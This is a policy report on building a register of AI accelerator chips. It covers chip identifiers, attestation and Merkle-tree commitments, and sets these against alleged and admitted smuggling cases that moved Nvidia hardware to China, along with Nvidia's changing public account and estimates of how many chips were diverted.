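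A register run by the United States and its partners would have no access to the records of China's foundries, even though the foundries are not secret. This is a large omission if the aim is to count all AI chips. Epoch AI's component model does not track Huawei, and its logic estimates cover only 3- to 5-nanometer wafers, so they leave out anything SMIC makes on older processes.

An outsider also can't treat the number of accelerators Huawei sells as SMIC's output, because some of them contain dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. While people believed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B's die, every unit sold seemed to be evidence of Chinese manufacturing capacity. The problem continued into 2025 because of the TSMC dies in the 910C. A sound estimate of SMIC's production has to subtract the imported dies, whose number is uncertain by roughly a million.

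Memory shipments can also help estimate output. An Ascend 910B uses four memory stacks, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for at most about 1.75 million accelerators. The actual number from this shipment would be lower because some packages fail and other Chinese companies probably bought some of the stacks. Huawei's total production could still be higher, since it could also use memory bought earlier or made in China. An actual count would require SMIC's test results and the packaging plants' records, which inspectors could get only under an agreement that included China.

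## Chip identities and ownership records

A chip register can track a finished package as a single object from final testing until it is shredded. The register records each accelerator's identifier, owner and site, and it works only if an inspector can match an entry to the accelerator in the rack. Accelerators carry several identifiers, and some are much easier to fake than others.

### The identifiers on an accelerator

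| Identifier | What it identifies | How an inspector reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic chip ID | One die | Through test pins on the board | It is not secret, so anyone can repeat it |
| Package marking | One finished package | By eye, after removing the heat sink | Printed on the surface |
| Board serial number | One board or card | From a label, or through software | Labels can move, and the owner runs the software |
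| Server serial number | The chassis | From a label, or through software | The accelerators inside may have changed |
| Device key | One chip | By sending a challenge to the running chip | Anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip |

Each die gets its own electronic chip ID before the foundry cuts up the wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Integrating Data From Design, Manufacturing, And The Field*. Naci Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that a tester usually blows tiny fuses inside the die in a pattern that encodes the production lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on the wafer. An ID might stand for lot 5, wafer 12, column 4, row 7.

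Manufacturers have their own reasons to track individual chips. Foundries have long used chip IDs to trace defects, as Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need for Traceability in Auto Chips* explains. Packaging firm UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) describes tracking each die through packaging and final test for products such as airbags and collision warning systems.

The fuses can be blown but not restored. Someone could corrupt an ID by blowing more of them, but they would have to rebuild part of the circuit to give the die a number of their choice, which is slow and likely to leave traces. A fused ID is therefore good evidence of a die's identity. But anyone who has read the number once can type it into a false inventory, so the inspector has to read it from the chip itself. Cankaya points out that this takes only an adapter on the board's test pins, without opening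 the package. Chip makers often lock those pins on finished products, though, so an inspector may need the maker's help.

Board serial numbers are more convenient. Nvidia (2023) explains in *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* that every card has a label with a serial number and a bar code, and that the owner can get the same number from the driver software. Many servers also report it through a management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. An owner can list thousands of accelerators this way without opening a server. But the list comes from the owner's own machines, so a dishonest owner could alter it.

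Counting board serial numbers could undercount GPUs. According to Nvidia's manual for its command-line tool, several GPUs on the same board may share one board serial number. The tool also lists a separate identifier for each GPU, called a UUID, and a register that counts accelerators would need something like it.

A printed label is the weakest evidence of a chip's identity, because it shows only that somebody attached it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in which smugglers set out thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say two of the participants moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes before a Commerce Department inspection. The defendants have not been convicted, but if the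 allegations are true, an inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found that every number matched.

Checking a device key would have exposed the replicas. Some accelerators, including the H100, hold a secret cryptographic key, and the maker can keep a list of the matching public keys. In a check called attestation, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. The number is new each time, so replaying an old response fails, and a non-working replica cannot sign anything. IAPS suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation.

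Attestation takes more time and requires a powered-on chip, so it can't verify chips in a sealed crate. It also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable governments, since the chips' keys don't appear to have been tested extremely rigorously. Shavit considers an unalterable ID and protection against key theft priorities for chip designers. The existing keys may be good enough against smugglers, who seem to have relied on stickers, but an agreement between states would need better ones. Even a perfect signature shows only which chip produced it, so locating the chip requires further measurements.

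### Linking dies to servers

The foundry's records list dies, while a customs form may list only servers. To connect the two, somebody has to record which die went into which package, which package went onto which board, and which board went into which server.

A hypothetical server has eight accelerators, each containing two logic dies. Each accelerator sits on its own small board, and the eight boards plug into one large baseboard. The register needs 33 links: 16 from dies to packages, 8 from packages to boards, 8 from boards to the baseboard, and 1 from the baseboard to the server. If the packaging plant fails to record its 16 links, the totals may still balance, but nobody can trace an accelerator found in the wrong country back to its wafer, or from there to the original order.

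A format for these records already exists. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes E142, a standard from the industry association SEMI that can represent an electronic product at every level from the wafer through the multi-die package to the finished system. E142 works well inside one factory. SEMI also began a standard for recording the chain of custody between companies, but decided to build consensus among the industry and other standards bodies first. A chip register would need this custody standard most, since most of the 33 links cross from one firm's records to another's at some point.

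Researchers are also working on physical links between parts. *InterPUF* (2026) proposes a design based on the interposer, the thin layer of wiring under the dies. Small manufacturing differences affect how fast signals travel along its wires, and these delays serve as a fingerprint that is very hard to copy. The manufacturer ties each die's identity to that fingerprint and records the wafer and lot. A die moved to another package should then fail the check. For now, a register would have to rely on the packaging plant's records.

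The last links, which connect each GPU to its place in a data center, are easier to collect. According to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), software can read a GPU's chassis serial number, slot, tray and position from the GPU itself. An owner could send the register an updated list of these locations every week, although the list would again come from the owner's computers.

Such updates matter because repairs keep breaking the links. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the invented country with 1,400,000 recorded chips would see 6,300 replacements a year, more than four times the 1,500 chips its inspectors could not explain. This is a small sample from one research center, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. Still, if nobody recorded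 ordinary repairs, they could easily hide the diversion of 1,500 chips.

When a technician swaps an accelerator, the server's contents change but its serial number doesn't. The register has to add the new accelerator and show where the old one went. The old one might go to a shredder, or the vendor might repair it and send it to a different customer. Repair staff already have much of this information, since Dell's *PowerEdge* support note explains how to find a failed GPU's slot from its serial number. An owner could also report working accelerators as failed and sell them. To catch this, the register would compare the owner's returns with the vendor's receipts, as it would for any other shipment.

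Some repairs move a working chip package onto a new board. A register based on board serial numbers will then show one accelerator scrapped and a different one with no earlier record, while a register based on die IDs will show the same accelerator with a new board number. It therefore makes sense to use the die ID as the permanent identity and treat the other numbers as details that can change.

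### The chip-owner directory

In Shavit's directory of chip owners, the most recent holder is responsible for missing chips. Suppose a server maker delivers 800 accelerators to a reseller, who reports selling them to a data center in Malaysia. The data center checks the identifiers and accepts 760. The remaining 40 stay in the reseller's name, even if its invoice lists all 800, so investigators know to ask the reseller first. This requires both sides to confirm each transfer. If only the seller had to confirm, the reseller could remove missing chips from its record by naming any buyer. Cankaya cites a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's ID together with the handover, so that neither side can easily deny the transfer later.

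*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that making the latest holder responsible gives every company in the chain a strong reason to detect and discourage diversion. American law is currently more lenient. IAPS explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. They may not ignore warning signs, however. Foreign resellers are also liable for their own sales, but American officials may need another government's help to see their records.

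Shavit's rule would do little against a shell company that accepts 800 accelerators and then dissolves. The register would show a complete chain of custody ending with a company that no longer exists. So somebody has to check that each new holder is a real business with a plausible use for the chips, ideally before the transfer goes through.

After the first sale, owners have to keep the register up to date. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. It argues that a register is especially useful against training runs spread over many sites, because these are less efficient and need more chips. When an owner reports a chip as destroyed, the register should mark the entry rather than delete it, so that if the chip's key later signs a challenge, the register will show that the report was false.

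Al Ramiah and colleagues would also record each chip's location and its owner's stated use for it. They warn that without routine checks the system could become merely symbolic. Shavit expects most of the reporting to fall on data-center operators, who are well placed to do it, and would exempt individual buyers as long as they hold only a small fraction of the chips.

None of this requires much new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes it as a near-term option. Most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers, according to *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, although a register's identifiers would need some further properties. Foreign data centers in the American Data Center Validated End User licensing program must already keep inventory logs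 and report twice a year, according to IAPS. For other buyers, the government's export filings show how many chips they have received over time but not how many they still hold.

### A public fingerprint of the production record

All of these checks assume that nobody has altered the original list of chips. Cankaya worries that an insider working for smugglers or a government could erase records of diverted chips from TSMC's database. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process. Cankaya argues that someone who can steal secrets might also be able to change production records.

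Under the proposed remedy, TSMC would keep the list of chip IDs private but publish a cryptographic commitment, a short number calculated from the whole list. If anyone changed the list afterward, it would no longer produce the published number.

The calculation uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. Real systems use a hash function, which turns any input into a number hundreds of bits long. This example uses a much weaker function that can be calculated by hand. It multiplies the first number by 37 and the second by 59, adds the results, and keeps the last three digits. TSMC first gives each chip a secret random number and calculates a fingerprint from the chip's ID and the secret.

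| Chip | ID | Secret number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 58 | 159 |
| B | 102 | 27 | 367 |
| C | 103 | 91 | 180 |
| D | 104 | 44 | 444 |

For chip A, 37 × 101 + 59 × 58 = 7,159, which gives 159. The same function then combines the fingerprints:

A and B: 37 × 159 + 59 × 367 = 27,536, which gives 536

C and D: 37 × 180 + 59 × 444 = 32,856, which gives 856

Root: 37 × 536 + 59 × 856 = 70,336, which gives **336**

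TSMC publishes only 336, known as the root. If an insider changes chip C's ID from 103 to 107, its fingerprint becomes 328, the fingerprint for C and D becomes 332, and the root becomes 420. Anyone who recalculates the root from the altered list will see that it doesn't match the published one. With only a thousand possible roots, a patient forger could find another list that also gives 336, but no one knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

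TSMC can also prove that one chip is on the list without showing the others. For chip C, it gives an inspector the ID 103, the secret number 91, D's fingerprint (444) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (536). The inspector calculates 180, then 856, then 336, without learning any other chip's ID. For a list of a million chips, each proof requires only about 20 fingerprints.

The secret numbers are needed because chip identifiers follow patterns, which makes them easier to guess. The inspector now has D's fingerprint, 444. Without a secret number, the inspector could try possible IDs until one produced that fingerprint. The serial numbers in Nvidia's guide have 13 digits, so at most 10 trillion are possible. A single gaming card can run that many through a standard hash function in under an hour.

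Cankaya would have TSMC publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips, without disclosing the batch's size. This would cost almost nothing, and web browsers already rely on the same technique for public logs of website certificates. Starting early would be best, because people are more likely to trust a commitment made before the dispute it helps to settle.

A matching root proves that the list is the same as when TSMC published the number, but not that the list was complete or accurate then, and it does not show where any chip is now. The dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo could all have been listed under Sophgo's name, and every root would still have matched.

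Cankaya considers the risk of a false original list "somewhat contrived", because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. This is a fair point about past production but a weaker one about future production, since a government that expects inspections has an obvious reason to keep some chips off the list from the start. The commitment would therefore help most against insiders who tamper with old records, and least against a foundry that cooperates with its government.

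It is also unclear what TSMC could commit to. Despite the title of the post, Cankaya only infers that TSMC "in all likelihood" has a suitable record, and does not document one. The inference is reasonable, given how long foundries have used chip IDs. But chip designers and contract test companies do some of the wafer testing, so they may hold part of the record. And because the tester burns in the IDs before packaging, the record would include dies that later failed, and someone would still have to link the dies to finished accelerators.

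### Keeping the register confidential

A complete register would be valuable to competitors because it would show how many accelerators Microsoft bought last quarter, which server makers supplied them, and where Microsoft was adding capacity. The die IDs would also reveal a foundry's yield. Each ID contains a wafer number and a position, so anyone with the full list could count the good dies on each wafer. For the invented foundry with 60 dies on a wafer, an average of 42 IDs per wafer would mean a 70 percent yield. That figure would be useful to an inspector, but foundries keep it confidential.

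The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised similar objections to a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for tracing products through supply chains. It warned that someone could use bulk queries to map a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers. A customer may also be a competitor, and could use the data to find and hire away a supplier's engineers. The association wants the tracing system to store only links to data that each company keeps for itself, with limits on who may ask, what they may ask about, and how often. It also wants participation to be voluntary.

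Limited queries would suit an inspector in a server room, who would enter a chip's identifier and learn whether the register assigns it to that site. Checking a sample of 200 chips would take 200 queries. Commitments could also keep most of the owner's list private. An owner with 50,000 accelerators would publish the root and length of a numbered inventory, the inspector would pick 200 positions at random, and the owner would reveal only those entries. The owner could not change an entry after learning which ones the inspector had chosen, because it had already committed to the list.

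The balance is harder to do this way, because the book stock is a total across all owners, which no set of single queries will produce. The organization that runs the register could calculate the totals itself and release only those and any discrepancies. Companies would then have to trust that organization with the full data, which the association calls a non-starter. The demand for voluntary participation is an even bigger problem. Voluntary participation may work for tracing counterfeit parts, since honest buyers and sellers both want to avoid them, but smugglers would stay out.

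The industry wants better tracing for its own purposes. Participants in a NIST workshop in April 2025 named it their top priority, and a second workshop followed in January 2026. There, Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* that cloud providers have to verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone. In their summary, *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026) report that companies will accept common standards and terms, but that few want to replace their internal systems or expose proprietary data, and that they did not agree on who should pay. Packages that combine dies from several vendors make tracing more urgent, because a buyer has to trust every contributor.

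One group at the workshop planned to agree within six months on a minimum set of data to share, and then run a trial. NIST planned to begin a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. All this work targets counterfeits and tampering rather than smuggling. Nvidia and TSMC, the companies that matter most to a register of accelerators, have not been prominent in it. The selected presentations listed for NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* include speakers from Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Micron, but none from either company.

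## How chips left the legal supply chain: the diversion cases

The industry's tracing projects target counterfeits, but smugglers have mostly dealt in genuine accelerators that someone paid for. In the main cases of 2023 to 2025, a buyer lied about who would use the chips, a seller believed the lie or helped invent it, and freight companies carried the servers toward China through a third country. Much of this account still consists of allegations because prosecutors filed many of the charges only in late 2025 and 2026.

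### How accelerators are sold

Nvidia often sells its chips to server makers rather than to data center owners. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that computer makers combine Nvidia's chips with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers. He called this supply chain "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

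Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants 100 servers. It asks a local reseller, which orders them from a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and the server maker buys 800 AI chips from Nvidia to build them. The server maker wants to know who will use the machines, so the reseller sends it a form naming the cloud company. Nvidia may know only that 800 chips went to the server maker. If the cloud company sells 300 of the chips a month later, the reseller, the server maker and Nvidia may never find out.

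American law made Southeast Asia an attractive route for smugglers. Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a license to ship advanced accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but sending the same chips on to China did require one. A smuggler therefore only had to deceive the seller about who the final user was.

### Shell companies in the United States

The best-documented scheme is Hao Global's, because its owner, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, has confessed. Hsu had kept the company dormant since 2014, but in October 2024 it began buying data-center hardware. Click2Houston (2025) reported from court documents that the company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, which is about $23,000 a chip.

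The supplier was in North Carolina, so the first sale was domestic and needed no export license. Hsu and others then falsified the shipping papers. Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) reports that some of the chips left the country as "adapter modules". The scheme received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

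Most of the chips on order never reached China. Hao Global paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, Covering Katy reports. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, puts the number at 1,776, about a quarter of the 7,032 that Hsu had agreed to buy. A register therefore has to record deliveries rather than orders, because treating Hao Global's whole order as missing would have overstated the loss about fourfold.

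The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's alleged partners bought Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, who said the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no license. At several American warehouses, workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to instruct them not to say the goods were going to China.

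Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, was a much smaller operation. Prosecutors charged the people behind it in November 2025. According to Dennis, the company received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and the group exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Epoch AI estimates that the 400 A100s have the computing power of about 126 H100s.

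In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in California. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 diverted H100s to the company. Reuters, which reviewed the court papers, described a 2023 invoice for more than $28 million that named a customer in Singapore. An American export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found no such company at the address.

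A larger case involves another Californian reseller, EarthMade Computer. Its owner, Greg Lui, was arrested on October 1, 2026, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly routed them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with paperwork that named permitted users. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Those payments alone should have raised questions, because a freight company has no use for AI servers.

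Prosecutors gave the size of this case in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If the rest cost the same and each server held eight accelerators, $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers containing about 8,500 chips. This estimate is rough at best, because prices vary by model and year.

### The Singapore case

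Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then the minister for home affairs and law, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. The authorities had begun investigating after an anonymous tip.

The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, which helps explain why the charge is fraud. Epoch AI lists about 5,600 H100s ($140 million) under the name of one of the accused, Li Ming, and about 10,000 more ($250 million) under Aperia, a cloud company. The two amounts add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case, so these entries probably describe it. Whether any of the chips reached China is less certain than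 the list makes it look, because a false end user proves only that the servers went to somebody else.

### The Supermicro case

In the largest case, unlike the others, some of the accused worked for the seller. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

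According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as though for its own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. There, a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents listed Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

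Company-1 ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers in fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of its revenue, Fortune (2026) reports. Company-1's purchases over 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion. Before new American restrictions were due to begin on May 13, 2025, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for the rest of the $2.5 billion, but it alleges that Company-1 had nowhere to put so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted. It estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them B200s. At the same average price of $31,000 per chip, $510 million would have bought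 about 16,000.

The replica servers mentioned in the previous section stood in for the missing ones when Supermicro audited a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025. A surveillance camera later filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen the stickers as they prepared some of the replicas for the Commerce Department's inspection. The brokers were still using the replicas, which suggests that the August audit had not exposed them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly lied to the department's officer during the visit.

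Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

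In December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, to the case and alleged that part of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who had placed the orders. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

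### Which record would have failed to match

The table compares the cases with the identifier, owner and site recorded in a chip register. Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted guilt, but the rest of the table describes charges.

| Case | Chips | Declared user or destination | Alleged real destination | How it came to light, or the main public evidence | Register entry that would have failed | Status, December 2026 |
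|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 7,032 H100s and H200s ordered; about 1,776 reached China | False recipients | China and Hong Kong | Transfers from China, seized goods | Site: the company had no data center | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | Nvidia GPUs, number not given | American buyers, or countries needing no license | China and Hong Kong | Relabeled goods, detained shipment | Owner: straw purchasers | Charged late 2025 |
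| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | Buyers in false contracts | China, through Malaysia and Thailand | Transfers from China, stopped shipment | Site: a company with a real-estate name | Charged November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s (estimate) | A customer in Singapore | China | Failed check of the customer's address | Owner: no such company at the address | Charged August 2025 |
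| EarthMade | Servers worth over $300 million; perhaps 8,500 chips | Permissible users | China, through Malaysia and Singapore | Payments from two shipping companies | Owner: no confirmation from the named user | Charged September 2026 |
| Singapore | About 15,600 H100s (estimate) | Users named to the suppliers | Malaysia; onward route unclear | Anonymous tip | Owner and site: servers held by others in Malaysia | Charged February 2025 |
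| Supermicro | About 80,000 sold to Company-1 (estimate) | Company-1 | China | Messages, camera footage | Identifier: a replica has no chip to answer | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao charged |

In these cases, the chips were diverted after a first sale that was usually lawful or looked lawful on paper. Nobody is accused of stealing them from a truck or warehouse. The production and delivery records used in the balance would therefore have been roughly right up to that sale. The false entry was nearly always the owner's name or the site's location.

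A register helps detect diversion only if someone checks it for mismatches. Hao Global could have listed the address of an empty office as the site, and the entry would have looked complete. The false entry would have been discovered when an inspector visited the address or a clerk noticed that a company with thousands of accelerators had reported no data center.

Domestic sales deserve more attention than they usually get. The Hao Global chips passed from a North Carolina supplier to a Texas buyer before they reached the border. A register that began at customs would have first recorded them under a false label, "adapter modules". To catch this scheme, a register would also have to cover resales within the United States, which would make it more burdensome for honest companies.

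Visits to buyers have had mixed results. The officer in Singapore who looked for ALX's customer found that the address was false. Nvidia's staff grew suspicious of Megaspeed when it would not let them inspect servers that were still in their boxes, Huang told senators, and Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-ship list. But the replicas apparently went undetected in Supermicro's own audit, and the suspects in a Taiwanese case over servers with B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, also passed an inspection. Epoch AI cites a press report that Nvidia insisted on seeing equipment installed because the order, from a broker known as William, was as large as $120 million. Epoch AI still lists 2,400 chips from that broker as diverted.

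In two of these examples the equipment was in storage, where an inspector can check boxes and stickers but cannot run a cryptographic challenge on chips that are switched off. Storage is also a convenient excuse, since new servers do sometimes wait for a building or a power connection. A sensible rule would be to count a boxed server as unverified until somebody has switched it on. If it is still in its box six months later, the owner should explain why, because servers lose value every month they sit idle.

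### Would better customer checks have been enough?

Registering every accelerator is a large undertaking, and sellers might have prevented most of these diversions by checking their customers properly. The shell companies support that view, because sellers could have noticed the warning signs without a database of serial numbers. One firm had done nothing for ten years before it ordered $160 million worth of chips. Another had a name from the property business. In the EarthMade case, the money came from freight companies.

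Even Company-1 should have failed a simple test of scale. Its roughly 80,000 chips would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. At 10 to 14 kilowatts each, those servers would need 100 to 140 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. That is the demand of a very large data center, and a seller could have asked for its location.

The people best placed to ask questions were allegedly part of the scheme. Supermicro had a compliance team, but the indictment describes it as a target of the deception. Liaw sat on the board, and the sales were worth billions. A stricter questionnaire would have led to more elaborate false answers. Detecting the diversion would have required someone outside the company to compare what Company-1 bought with what it was running, using records that Supermicro's salespeople could not edit.

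Sellers who check buyers separately can also miss a buyer who uses the same data center to justify several orders, however careful their staff are. For example, a cloud company with a real data center that has room for 2,000 AI chips could order 2,000 from each of three server makers. Each maker would inspect the lease, the power contract and the empty hall, and be satisfied. The company could then install one order and send the other 4,000 chips to China. A shared register would stop this at the second order, because it would show that the company already had as many chips as its building could hold.

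The server makers could catch the buyer without a shared register if each returned later to read the serial numbers of its own machines. To do this, each would have to record every serial number it sold, which amounts to keeping a private register. The choice is therefore between many partial registers and a shared one, at least for catching buyers more capable than Hao Global.

The wider license requirement of November 2026 now covers some of the kinds of sales seen in the diversion cases, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes. Officials will see more of the buyers before the chips leave the country. They still would not have seen Hao Global's purchase in North Carolina, and a license does not show where the chips are a year later.

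Better customer checks would probably have stopped Hao Global, Janford and ALX, and perhaps EarthMade. They would have been much less likely to stop the scheme at Supermicro, which involved several times as many chips as all the others combined. A register would have made that scheme harder, provided that inspectors tested the chips rather than relying on stickers.

### Diversion in ordinary trade records

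Prosecutors see the cases that somebody has reported or that agents have found by chance. In September 2026, C4ADS looked for others by searching trade data from Southeast Asia. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, close to the price of a single EarthMade server. Together they were worth about half of one percent of what Company-1 bought from Supermicro, though many small shipments like these could add up to a large amount.

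C4ADS's total is modest because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. It would have missed a smuggler who wrote "adapter modules" instead of "Nvidia" on the customs form. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They are best read as evidence that the routes exist and that some shippers felt little need to hide what they were sending.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for the buyers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Companies without the usual credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

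These records show that restricted chips arrived, but not how they got there. To find out whether one of the 56 had come through a Malaysian reseller, a shop in Shenzhen or Company-1, an investigator would need the chip's identifier and the name of its last registered owner. With those, the investigator could trace a single university's purchase back to the company that had lost the chip, and identify everything else that company had bought.

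### Nvidia's changing account

For a long time Nvidia maintained that its most advanced chips were not being diverted. In Taipei in May 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and could not be carried off in a backpack, and said that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully.

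The argument about weight was irrelevant because the accused smugglers used freight companies. The claim about evidence was already hard to defend because Singapore had charged three men in February over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. According to the later indictment, $510 million worth of Supermicro's servers were on their way to China in the weeks before Huang spoke, though he may well not have known about them.

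By July 2025 Nvidia was making a different argument. When the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of its chips had reached China in three months, the company replied that building data centers from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it provided service and support only for authorized products. This argument did not deny that smuggling happened.

Huang went further on December 3, 2026, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He said employees of one systems maker, which he did not name, had worked to divert machines to China, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026).

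Other parts of the testimony were closer to the old position. Huang had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that, as far as he knows, Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This can be reconciled with the admission because Nvidia's customer is often the server maker, and Supermicro as a company is not accused of anything. A chip can reach China through a dishonest employee, a reseller or a false end user without any of Nvidia's direct customers deciding to send it there.

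*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China. Huang answered, "I made statements that were truthful," as quoted in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026).

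The written statement also concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone, and promises to share information with the government. Nvidia has created a post for a chief compliance officer and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. The offer to share information may matter most for chip accounting, because any register of Nvidia's accelerators would have to start with the company's sales records. Senators also pressed Huang on how many chips had been diverted, as McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, but the written statement gives no number.

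## Estimates of how many chips were diverted

The most detailed published estimate of AI chips smuggled to China is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

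Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on alleged diversions from the legal supply chain outside China and the other on sellers inside China. Many of the inputs are guesses, so Epoch AI gave each input a range and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The median is the middle result.

### From known cases to a total

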